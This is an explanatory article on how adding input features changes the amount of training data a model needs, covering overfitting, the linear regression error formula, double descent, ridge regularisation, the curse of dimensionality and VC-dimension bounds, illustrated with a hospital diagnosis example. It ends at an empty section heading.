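# Input features and sample size: how much more data a model needs when it is given more inputs

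## Features, training examples and generalisation error

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm builds a prediction rule from past cases with known answers. Each past case is a training example, and each measured input to the rule is a feature. Statisticians call features covariates, predictors or explanatory variables. Adding features gives the rule more information about each case, but the algorithm has to estimate more from the same examples, so the rule's errors on new cases can rise or fall.

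A hospital might want to predict a disease using records on 100 patients, each with a confirmed diagnosis. It could use 5 measurements per patient, such as age, weight, blood pressure and two blood tests, or it could use 500, most of them the activity levels of genes. The number of training examples, n, is 100 in both cases, while the number of features, d, is either 5 or 500.

Five hundred features is not many by the standards of medical research. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, described gene-expression studies with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 variables in the raw data. Recent papers still use datasets with far more features than cases. The largest of the 14 biological datasets in *KGroups* (2026), a paper on feature selection, has 187 cases and 19,993 features. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a neural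 network pretrained on many tables, includes a benchmark of six datasets with 102 to 322 cases and 1,117 to 22,215 features.

### Errors on old cases and on new ones

The hospital already knows the diagnoses of its 100 patients and needs the model for new ones. The model should therefore be judged by its generalisation error, which is its average error on new cases from the same source as the training data. The training error, which is the error on the training examples, can be a very poor guide to the generalisation error. A model has overfitted if it fits its training examples much better than it predicts new cases.

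von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give a case simple enough to work out by hand. Nine cases in ten have the label "+1", whatever the value of the single feature. A nearest-neighbour rule looks up the most similar training example and copies its label. On the training data it makes no mistakes, since every example is its own nearest neighbour. On a new case it is wrong when the new label and the copied label differ, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Always answering "+1" would be wrong 10% of the time. More data does not close the gap, because the rule goes on copying the odd labels along with the typical ones.

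To estimate the generalisation error, the hospital can train on 80 of its patients and test on the other 20, or use cross-validation, which rotates the groups so that every patient is tested once. Such estimates are rough. If the true error is 20%, a test on 20 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Hua, Xiong and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal number of features as a function of sample size*, warn against trying many feature sets and keeping the one with the lowest estimated error. With a small sample, some set will probably look far better than it is, and because the estimates vary more for large feature sets, the chosen set may well be a large one.

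### Why the ideal predictor never loses by an extra feature

Suppose the hospital knew the true distribution, meaning the exact probability of disease for every combination of measurements. The best possible rule would then be to predict "ill" whenever that probability was at least one half. This rule is called the Bayes classifier, and its error is the Bayes error. The Bayes error is usually above zero because patients with identical measurements can have different diagnoses. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best guess is wrong for 40% of them.

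An extra feature can never raise the Bayes error. Any rule on d features is also a rule on d + 1 features that ignores the last one, so the best rule on d + 1 features does at least as well as the best rule on d. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), which concerns the diagnosis of scrapie in sheep, reaches the same result for yes/no features by considering one group of identical cases at a time. Suppose 70% of the patients with a certain pattern of results are ill. The ideal rule predicts "ill" for all of them and errs on 30%. A new marker then splits the group into equal halves. If the disease rates in the halves are 85% and 55%, the best prediction is still "ill" for both, and the error stays at 30%. If the rates are 95% and 45%, the best prediction for the second half becomes "not ill", and the error drops to 25%.

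The gains from adding predictors tend to shrink. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* points out that once an early predictor has removed much of the avoidable error, all later predictors together can remove only what is left above the Bayes error.

None of this carries over to a model fitted to data, because learning algorithms have no access to the underlying distribution (Kohavi and John, 1997, *Wrappers for feature subset selection*). A fitted model has to learn from the examples which features to ignore, and an irrelevant feature can match the diagnosis by chance. If all 500 of the hospital's measurements were as unrelated to the disease as coin tosses, each would have about a 2.8% chance of agreeing with the diagnosis in 60 or more of 100 patients. Among 5 such measurements, probably none would agree that often, but among 500, about 14 would. Each of those 14 would look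 like a modest test for the disease but would be right only half the time on new patients. With 1,000 patients, the chance that a given measurement reaches 60% agreement is below one in a billion, so almost certainly none of the 500 would.

Kohavi and John show that irrelevant features can increase error, using a standard artificial problem in which three of the six features have no bearing on the answer. Given all six, the decision-tree program C4.5 grew a tree with 15 internal nodes, five of which tested irrelevant features, and its error was 24.3%. With only the three relevant features, its error was 11.1%.

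### The two parts of the error

Every learning method chooses from some class of models, for example all weighted sums of the features, or all neural networks of a given design. One can therefore split the error of the fitted model:

generalisation error = error of the best model in the class + estimation error

The best model in the class is the one with the lowest expected error under the true distribution. The estimation error is the extra error the fitted model has because it is trained on finitely many examples. von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the best model's error into the Bayes error and an approximation error, which arises when the class is too narrow to contain the Bayes classifier.

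Adding a feature tends to lower the best model's error. For weighted sums, that error cannot rise, since giving the new feature a weight of zero recovers the old model. But the added feature also tends to raise the estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, liken the difficulty to testing many hypotheses at once, since a small dataset cannot reliably distinguish many candidate models. Hua and colleagues write both parts as functions of d. Adding features improves accuracy as long as the best model's error falls faster than the estimation error rises. Beyond that point, accuracy starts to fall with further features, a pattern known as peaking. According to *A Structured Approach to the Analysis of Remote Sensing Images* (2019), a lower Bayes error is realised only with a large enough training sample.

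Sometimes an informative feature does not lower the error of the best model a method can produce. Kohavi and John give an example with three yes/no features, A, B and C, with all eight combinations equally likely. The answer is "yes" when C is true, or when A and B are both true. The Bayes error is 12.5% using C alone and zero using all three features. But if the method can only produce rules that join conditions with "and", its best rule is still "C", with an error of 12.5%. Adding A and B therefore cannot reduce the method's error, but it may lead the method to choose a worse rule.

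Brown and Ali show that the two parts are not in general the same as bias and variance, the names many writers give them, although the values coincide for ordinary least-squares regression. They also discuss a further term, the optimisation error, which arises when training stops at a model that is not the best available fit to the data. The trade-off can also fail for models with more parameters than examples, where the error may rise to a peak and then fall again as the model grows (double descent). Optimisation error and double descent mostly concern neural networks.

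### Irrelevant, redundant and weakly informative features

How much a new feature can lower the best model's error depends on what it adds to the features already there.

A feature is irrelevant if it carries no information about the answer, either alone or together with the others. Some features are informative only in combination. In an example from Guyon and Elisseeff, the cases of one class lie near two opposite corners of a square and those of the other class lie near the remaining two. Neither coordinate separates the classes by itself, but the pair separates them well. A gene that shows no link to the disease on its own may therefore still be worth including.

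A feature is redundant if the other features already contain all its information about the answer, as when weight in pounds is listed alongside weight in kilograms. Correlated features are not necessarily redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that two measurements of the same thing with independent noise are not truly redundant, because averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √2. Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, argue that when there are many features, finding the relevant ones is not enough and redundancy must be analysed separately. Kohavi and John's older term "weakly relevant" describes a feature whose removal would make the ideal predictor worse only if certain other features were also absent. Weight in pounds is weakly relevant in this sense, even if it reveals a lot about the disease,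 because weight in kilograms provides the same information.

A weakly informative feature adds a little, but many of them together can add a great deal. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) shows that dropping features raises the Bayes error by at most √(2ν), where ν measures the information they hold about the answer beyond what the remaining features supply. This limit is zero for a redundant feature and low for a single weak one. In the model of *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (2012), an ideal predictor that knows which K features are relevant and takes a majority vote among them has an error of at most e^(−2γ²K), where γ is each feature's edge over guessing. If each feature is right 60% of the time, γ is 0.1, so a vote of 100 features errs at most 13.5% of the time and a vote of 500 less than 0.01%. The hospital doesn't know which features are relevant, so it would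 have to distinguish them from the 14 or so features that are no better than coin tosses but look just as good on 100 patients.

### Regularisation, and features versus parameters

Dropping features is one defence. Another is regularisation, which means any pressure in training towards simpler models. In its most common form the algorithm minimises

training error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

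instead of the training error alone. With a large λ, a feature earns a sizeable weight only if it improves the fit by enough to cover the penalty, which a slight chance agreement seldom does. Useful weights shrink too, so the method accepts some loss of fit in exchange for a lower estimation error. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights drives many of them to exactly zero, which amounts to removing features. Stopping the training of a network early is also a form of regularisation.

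The weights are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and their number can differ from d. In a weighted sum, each feature has one weight. In a fully connected neural network, each feature feeds every unit of the first layer, so a new input adds one weight per unit. If the hospital's network has 100 units in that layer, 5 features need 500 first-layer weights and 500 features need 50,000. In *Weight Predictor Network with Feature Selection for Small Sample Tabular Biomedical Data*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2022) calculate that a network with about 20,000 features and five layers of 100 units has 98% of its parameters in the first layer. They suspect that this concentration contributes to overfitting.

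Still, the number of parameters and the number of features can change independently. Margeloiu and colleagues use two small auxiliary networks to generate the first-layer weights, which cuts the number of trainable parameters by about 90% while keeping every feature available. Conversely, widening a network adds parameters without adding inputs. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports experiments in which bias and variance both fell as networks grew wider. But widening adds no new patient measurements that could correlate with the outcome by chance, so results about wide networks do not settle what happens when the number of features, d, rises.

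### Learning curves and feature curves

A method's error thus depends on both the number of training examples, n, and the number of features, d. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, picture this as a surface over n and d whose height is the generalisation error, averaged over many possible training sets of that size. Fixing d gives a learning curve, which plots error against n, and fixing n gives a feature curve, which plots error against d.

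In an invented example, the best model's error is 20% with 5 features, 14% with 50 and 10% with 500, and the estimation error is 5 percentage points times d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples.

| Features (d) | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 250 | Error at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.3% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| 500 | 35.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |

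Each row is a learning curve and each column is a feature curve. With 100 patients, error falls and then rises steeply as features are added, while with 1,000 it falls throughout. The learning curve for 500 features crosses the one for 5 features at just under 250 patients and the one for 50 features at about 560. Beyond each crossing, the larger feature set has the lower error.

The shape of a feature curve depends on the order in which features are added. Where there is no natural order, Viering and Loog recommend averaging over many random subsets of features. For learning curves, they recommend retuning settings such as λ at every sample size n, because the best value for 50 patients may be a bad one for 5,000.

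The term "learning curve" can also mislead. In work on neural networks it often means a plot of error against training time, counted in passes over the same data. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) distinguishes "epoch-wise" from "sample-wise" curves. The hospital cannot use an epoch-wise curve to decide whether to recruit more patients, because the number of patients is the same at every point on it.

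In practice, error does not always fall as smoothly as it does in the table. Yan and colleagues measured curves of error against sample size for a wide range of methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. The share was 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks.

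## How an extra feature changes the error of linear regression

Least-squares linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features, using the weights that minimise the total squared error on the training examples. The hospital could use it to predict a patient's blood pressure a year ahead. Its generalisation error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values on new cases, and statisticians can calculate exactly how an extra feature changes this error.

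The exact results assume D independent candidate features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of all D features plus normally distributed noise. Statisticians call the true weights coefficients. The analyst picks d of the features without looking at the training data and fits their weights to n examples.

### The error formula

Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, studied this model with fewer features than examples. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, restate the result and extend it to more features than examples. For d ≤ n − 2,

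expected squared error = U × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

where U is the variance of the noise plus the squared coefficients of all the features left out.

U is the error of the best model that uses only the d included features. Because the features are independent, the included ones contain no information about the missing ones, so whatever the missing ones contribute to the outcome acts as extra noise.

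The second factor comes from error in estimating the weights. To estimate the weight of one feature, least squares can use only the part of that feature's values that the other d − 1 features cannot reproduce. The feature's values on n training examples can vary in n independent directions, and the other features take up d − 1 of them, leaving n − d + 1. The squared length of the leftover part therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom, and the variance of the estimated weight is U divided by that squared length. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom averages 1/(k − 2), so the variance of each weight averages U/(n − d − 1). The d weights add d × U/(n − d − 1) to the error, and adding this to U gives the formula.

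With 100 patients, the second factor is 1.05 for 5 features, 2.02 for 50 and 11 for 90. The estimation error is close to U × d/n when d is much smaller than n, but it grows far faster as d approaches n. At d = n − 1 and d = n, the leftover part has only two and one degrees of freedom, respectively, so the average of its inverse is infinite.

### When one more feature pays

Suppose the analyst already uses d features and adds another with true coefficient b. U falls by b², and n − d − 1 falls by one. The error goes down if

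(U − b²)/(n − d − 2) < U/(n − d − 1)

which simplifies to

b²/U > 1/(n − d − 1)

The left-hand side is the share of the unexplained variance that the new feature accounts for. With 100 patients and 5 features already in the model, a sixth feature must account for more than 1.1% of the unexplained variance to reduce the error. The threshold rises to 2.0% with 50 features and 11% with 90, so the same feature can reduce the error of a model with few features but increase the error of a model with many. With 1,000 patients, the threshold is about 0.1% in all three cases.

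An irrelevant feature has b = 0 and always raises the error in this range. The increase is small when there are many more examples than features. With 100 patients, adding an irrelevant feature raises the error by 1.1% if the model already uses 5 features, but by 12.5% if it already uses 90.

Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best number of features is a small fraction of the number of data points. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, wrote that with many predictors it is "rarely wise" to fit them all by least squares. Because the analyst does not know U, Breiman and Freedman propose a criterion called S_p, which replaces U in the formula with an estimate from the training errors. They show that choosing the number of features with S_p is optimal in the limit of many features.

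### Where two learning curves cross

The rule extends to groups. If k new features together account for a share s of the unexplained variance, they lower the error once

n > d + 1 + k/s

Suppose a model with 10 features has U = 1.0, and adding 10 more features lowers U to 0.9. Then k = 10 and s = 10%, so the two models' learning curves cross at n = 10 + 1 + 100 = 111.

| Training examples (n) | Error with 10 features | Error with 20 features |
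|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.53 | 2.90 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| 111 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The crossing point depends heavily on how informative the new features are. The curves would have crossed at 31 examples if the features had removed half of the unexplained variance, and at 1,011 if they had removed 1%.

### More features than examples

Once d exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the analyst needs a way to choose among them. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most neural-network training, reaches this solution if it starts with all weights at zero.

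Belkin and colleagues derive the error of the minimum-norm solution for d ≥ n + 2:

expected squared error = S × (1 − n/d) + U × (1 + n/(d − n − 1))

where S is the sum of the squared coefficients of the features in use. The error is infinite for d = n − 1, n and n + 1.

The first term arises because n examples cover only n of the d directions in feature space. The minimum-norm solution has no component in the uncovered directions, so on average it misses a fraction 1 − n/d of the signal, which grows with d. The second term shrinks as d grows. Near d = n, fitting the noise exactly requires very large weights. With many more features, as Hastie and colleagues explain, the solution can spread the same fit over more, smaller weights, so the noise adds less error to new predictions. Double descent appears when the second term falls faster than the first rises.

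### Random order and order of usefulness

Whether it is worth using more features than examples (d > n) depends on the order in which the features are added. Belkin and colleagues compare two orders for D = 100 candidate features and n = 40 examples. The noise variance is 1/25, and the squared coefficients add up to 1, with the j-th largest proportional to 1/j². In the first order, the analyst adds features at random. In the second, which they call "prescient", the analyst knows the true coefficients and adds the most useful features first. With these settings, the formulas give the following errors.

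| Features in use (d) | Random order | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 39–41 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, the error rises from the first feature. A randomly chosen feature has a squared coefficient of 0.01 on average, which is just under 1% of the unexplained variance. By the break-even rule, even the first feature would need 1/39, or 2.6%, to break even. The error with fewer than n features is never lower than with none, but with all 100 features it falls to 0.67, the lowest value in that column.

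When the most useful features are added first, the error is lowest with 14 features, well below n. That error is less than a fifth of the error with all 100 features. Past the peak, the error falls again, to about 0.44 at 53 features, and then rises slowly because the remaining features carry almost no signal. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 1/25, the best number of features would be 4.

An analyst who can rank the features, even roughly, should therefore use few of them. Belkin and colleagues associate this case with scientific work on carefully chosen measurements. They associate the random order with problems where features are plentiful but individually too weak to select. *Double Descent*, a statistician's account from 2024, argues that double descent requires "some dross among the sequence of models".

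Using all the features is best only if the signal is also strong enough. Belkin and colleagues show that when features are added in random order, all D give the lowest error if the ratio of signal to noise variance exceeds D/(D − n − 1). That limit is about 1.7 in their example, where the ratio is 25. If the noise variance were 1 instead, using all 100 features would give an error of 2.28, worse than the 2.00 from using none. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, find a similar dependence when the features are waves of D different frequencies. They measure the error in the estimated coefficients. With a total signal of 1 and a total noise of σ², this error is 1 + (σ² − 1)n/D for all D features and 1 for none, so using all of them is better than using none only if the noise is weaker than the signal.

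### The same peak along the learning curve

The formulas depend on both d and n, so a peak at d = n on the feature curve is also a peak at n = d on the learning curve. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, demonstrated this with 1,000 features, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. Excluding the unpredictable noise in new cases, the error is 1 with no data. The formula gives an error of about 0.19 with 900 examples, 0.54 with 980 and 1.11 with 990, which is worse than with no data. The model needs about 1,053 examples to match its accuracy with 900, and with 2,000 the error falls to 0.01.

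Nakkiran attributes the peak to the last examples added. When n is close to d, a new example is almost a linear combination of the earlier ones, and only a small part of it points in a new direction. To fit the example's outcome exactly, the model has to put a large weight on that part.

For example, suppose a model has two features and both true weights are 1. The first training example has feature values (1, 0) and outcome 1, so the minimum-norm weights are (1, 0). The second has feature values (1, 0.1). Its outcome should be 1.1, but noise of 0.2 makes it 1.3. The only weights that fit both examples are (1, 3), because the second weight has to produce the remaining 0.3 from a feature value of 0.1. Adding the second example therefore raises the squared distance from the true weights from 1 to 4.

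*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error as well as its mean, and compares confidence intervals to confirm that more data can hurt. The deterioration is therefore not caused by a few extreme cases raising the average.

Researchers knew of the peak long before it was named double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 paper by Vallet and co-workers, who found it on learning curves for artificial data and showed that regularisation helps. Opper and co-workers gave a first theoretical account in 1990. In 2000, Duin published feature curves of the same shape for real data.

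Loog and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment by Skurichina and Duin, in which adding random features improved a linear classifier that had as many features as examples. The formula is consistent with this result. With 40 examples, 40 features that carry all the signal and a noise variance of 1/25, the expected error is infinite. Adding 40 irrelevant features reduces it to 0.58 by moving the model away from the peak. The break-even rule does not apply to such cases because it holds only when the enlarged model has at most n − 2 features.

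Not every linear method has this problem. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, report experiments and theory in which support vector machines show no peak on the learning curve. These machines place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Other work, the survey adds, has found peaks on feature curves for a loss function of the kind they use.

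### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression can avoid the peak without adding or removing features. It adds the λ penalty on squared weights to least squares, which discourages very large weights. Hastie and colleagues show that with the best λ the error curve has no peak at d = n, and that ridge has lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of d to n when the features are independent.

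Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove a stronger result about the learning curve. For independent normal features, if the algorithm adds the penalty to the total squared error, the best value is

λ = d × noise variance / total signal

where the total signal is the sum of the squared coefficients. With this penalty, an extra example never raises the expected error, whatever the values of n, d and the true coefficients. In their example with 500 features, a noise variance of 0.25 and a total signal of 1, the best λ is 125. A larger penalty also gives an error that never rises with n, though the error itself is higher.

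The proof also shows how the remedy works. The expected error is the noise variance σ² plus a sum of d terms of the form

σ² / (s² + λ)

with one value of s for each independent direction in feature space. The value of s measures how much the training examples vary in that direction. Without a penalty, a direction with s close to zero contributes an enormous error, which is what happens near n = d. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator. An extra example can raise the values of s but never lower them, so every term falls or stays the same.

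The penalty λ has to suit the problem. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that for any fixed λ there are noise levels and ratios of d to n at which more data still raise the error. In *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025), the error of a regression on 512 features with a penalty of 0.00001 has a high peak at n = 512. Cross-validation can find a good λ. Hastie and colleagues show that for independent features and large n and d, choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same error as the ideal λ.

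Irrelevant features still increase the error after the peak is removed. For independent features, the error of well-tuned ridge regression depends on the total signal but not on how many features carry it. Suppose that 25 features carry a total signal of 1, the noise variance is 0.04, and there are 100 examples. Hastie and colleagues' formula for large samples gives an error beyond the noise of about 0.013. Adding irrelevant features raises this error to 0.18 when there are 100 features in total and to 0.62 when there are 250. Ridge shrinks the weights in every direction by the same rule, so it cannot single out the 25 useful features. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights is better at this.

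The effect is different when the added features carry signal. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model whose features are random mixtures of a larger set of inputs, so each new feature adds a similar amount of information. With the best penalty, adding such features never raises the expected error. Hastie and colleagues examine an intermediate case, in which each new feature adds less than the one before. The error of tuned ridge is then lowest around d = n, where the error of unpenalised least squares is highest.

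### Correlated features and the other assumptions

Real measurements are rarely independent. Weight, blood pressure and blood sugar are correlated, and so are the activity levels of many genes. Hastie and colleagues note that when d < n, the prediction error of least squares does not depend on the correlations among the features in the model. Correlation makes the individual weights harder to estimate, but the errors in the weights largely cancel in the predictions.

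Correlation between the features in the model and the missing ones changes U. If all the variables are jointly normal, the features in the model can partly predict the missing ones, and only the part they cannot predict counts as extra noise. The break-even rule still applies if b² is the variance that a new feature explains beyond the features already in the model, so a largely redundant feature is likely to fail it.

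Above d = n, correlations between features can change how extra features affect the error. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model in which a small number of hidden variables determine the outcome and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Their simulations use 20 hidden variables and, in one set of runs, 400 examples. Past the peak, the error falls steadily as features are added, and it is lowest with the largest number of features, because each new feature helps average out the measurement noise in the others. As the number of features becomes very large, the best ridge penalty goes to zero, because the measurement noise already acts like a penalty. Gene-expression data may resemble this model if a few biological processes drive thousands of genes. In that case, results for independent features would be too pessimistic.

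Work since 2023 has extended the theory to correlated features. Nakkiran and colleagues had conjectured that tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more data when the features are normally distributed and correlated. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) proves a version for large numbers of samples n and features d: the error of optimally tuned ridge regression never falls as d/n rises. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that ridge regression can remain optimal for correlated features if the signal is spread evenly over the directions in which the data vary.

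Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, find that the peak stays at d = n if the dependence that remains between features after removing linear correlation grows more slowly than d. Otherwise, the peak can move unpredictably. For d well above n, they bound the error in terms of the condition number, which is the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. The bound is tighter when the features vary about equally in all directions.

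The normal distribution is needed mainly to make the results exact at small n. Hastie and colleagues obtain the same curves in the limit of large n and d for independent features with other distributions, if extreme values are rare enough. Uneven noise is a more serious problem. Nakkiran and colleagues construct an example with two features in which one direction is free of noise and the other, seen in 2% of cases, is very noisy. Because ridge regression applies the same penalty to both directions, its expected error with the best penalty rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. The increase is tiny, but it shows that tuning the penalty does not guarantee, for all data, that adding examples won't raise the error.

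For applied work, the most restrictive assumption is probably that the analyst chooses the features without looking at the training data. In practice, analysts often use that data to select features, so part of the chosen features' apparent value is due to chance, and the formula underestimates the model's error. Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, called analytical results for this situation "difficult, if not impossible" and used simulation instead.

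Neural networks are further from the model but still related to it. When training barely changes a very wide network's weights, the network behaves approximately like a linear regression, as Hastie and colleagues explain. The features of that regression are quantities computed from the patient's measurements, one for each weight in the network. Because d then corresponds to the number of weights, a network with only 5 inputs can be far past the peak. Loog and Viering cite work in which the learning curve can peak twice, once where n equals the number of inputs and once where n equals the number of parameters, depending on how nonlinear the model is.

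Regularisation seems to help neural networks too. Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks to classify images, varying the networks' width but not the number of inputs. With little or no penalty, the error rose to a peak and then fell as the networks grew wider. With the best penalty at each width, it fell almost throughout. Hastie and colleagues caution, however, that the linear approximation leaves out the learning of features from the data, which is central to what networks do.

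## General bounds on how data needs grow with dimension

The formulas for linear regression apply when the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. If the outcome can depend on the features in other ways, the number of examples a model needs can grow exponentially with d. How fast this number grows depends on the assumptions made about the data and the relationship between features and outcome.

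### The curse of dimensionality

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in his work on dynamic programming, a method for planning sequences of decisions. Suppose the hospital divides the range of each measurement into ten intervals and wants a past patient for every combination of intervals, or cell. One measurement gives 10 cells, two give 100, and d give 10^d. With five measurements there are 100,000 cells, so 100 patients leave at least 99.9% of them empty. With 500 measurements, splitting each range into just "high" and "low" still gives about 3 × 10^150 cells.

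A prediction rule doesn't need a patient in every cell if it can use patients in nearby cells, but with many features hardly any patients are nearby. Suppose the d features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule averages over a cube that contains 1% of all patients. Each side of the cube has length 0.01^(1/d), which is 0.1 for 2 features, 0.63 for 10 and 0.99 for 500. With 500 features, patients in the same cube can therefore differ by almost the full range on every measurement.

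Distances between patients also become more alike as features are added. For two random patients in this example, the standard deviation of the distance is about 28% of its average with 5 features, but only 2.6% with 500. With 500 features, a new patient's nearest neighbour is therefore scarcely more similar to them than anyone else is. Independent features are an unfavourable case, however. Correlated features leave more contrast between distances, and features that separate the ill from the healthy can increase it.

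### The minimax rate

In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out how fast the error can fall if all one knows about the true function is how smooth it is. With smoothness s = 1, a small change in the features changes the function's value by at most a proportional amount. With s = 2 the same holds for its slopes, and so on. The best achievable squared error, leaving out the noise in new cases, then falls in proportion to

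n^(−2s/(2s + d))

This is the minimax rate. Some methods reach it, and no method can beat it for every function of that smoothness.

The rate can be derived by dividing the feature space into cubes with sides of length h and predicting the average outcome in each cube. When s = 1, the function varies by about h within a cube, which contributes about h² to the squared error. Each cube contains about n × h^d examples, so the noise in its average contributes about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cubes reduce the first contribution but increase the second. The two contributions balance when h = n^(−1/(2 + d)), which gives an error of about n^(−2/(2 + d)). For smoother functions, fitting a polynomial in each cube reduces the first contribution to h^(2s).

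Halving the error therefore takes 2^((2s + d)/(2s)) times as much data.

| Features (d) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 | Linear regression, n far above d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 11 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |

Extra smoothness can offset extra features only if s grows with d. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, calls these rates "extremely slow" for the large d typical of neural networks and considers even the huge samples in such applications far too small to compensate.

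When estimation error falls slowly with sample size, a larger feature set needs more data before it predicts better than a smaller one. In an invented example, the best predictor has a squared error of 0.3 with 2 features and 0.1 with 10. For linear regression, the two learning curves cross at n = 15, according to the formulas in the previous section. If the estimation error is instead n^(−2/(2 + d)), the larger set overtakes the smaller one only at about n = 12,000.

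### VC dimension and linear classifiers

Linear models avoid exponential growth because they have one weight per feature. For classifiers, the standard measure of how much a class of models can fit is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some model in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*).

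Straight lines in a plane shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points. For example, if the four points form a square, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. V is therefore 3 when d = 2, and in general linear classifiers on d features have V = d + 1.

With more than V examples, the class can no longer reproduce every labelling. For 100 patients there are about 10^30 possible labellings, but a class with V = 6 can produce fewer than 10^10 of them. A good fit is then some evidence of a real pattern. A classic form of the resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

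error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(V × (ln(2n/V) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n]

To bring the square-root term down to 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 26,000 patients for a linear classifier on 5 features and about 2 million for one on 500. The number of patients needed grows almost in proportion to d. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, every learning method needs a number of examples at least proportional to V.

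### The VC dimension of neural networks

In most modern networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between c × W × L × log(W/L) and C × W × L × log W, where c and C are constants. The number of features affects these bounds through W.

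A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has about 10,800 weights with 5 features and 60,300 with 500. Leaving out the constants and using base-2 logarithms, the upper bound W × L × log W is about 430,000 for the smaller network and 2.9 million for the larger. The hundredfold increase in features raises the bound less than sevenfold because most of the smaller network's weights lie between its hidden layers. Bartlett and colleagues refine the bound by replacing L with an average depth that is close to L if most weights are near the input and close to 1 if most are near the output. Extra features add all their weights at the input, so they also raise this average depth.

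Such bounds are no use for choosing a sample size. Even for the linear classifier with 5 features, the guarantee for 100 patients allows an error 56 percentage points above the training error, which is worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing. By comparison, linear regression on 5 features and 100 examples has an expected error only 5% above that of the best linear model, if the data meet the assumptions of the previous section. The gap between the guarantee and actual performance is greater for neural networks. Schmidt-Hieber cites AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million images, too few for a bound that grows with the number of weights to guarantee anything about its error.

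The guarantee is loose because it has to hold for every distribution of data and for every model in the class, including models that training would hardly ever produce. For their lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that stores arbitrary labels in the binary digits of its weights. The first layer selects a weight, and the later layers read out the required digit. Ordinary training on patient records is unlikely to produce such weights, but the network's VC dimension is high because they are possible.

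### Bounds based on the size of the weights

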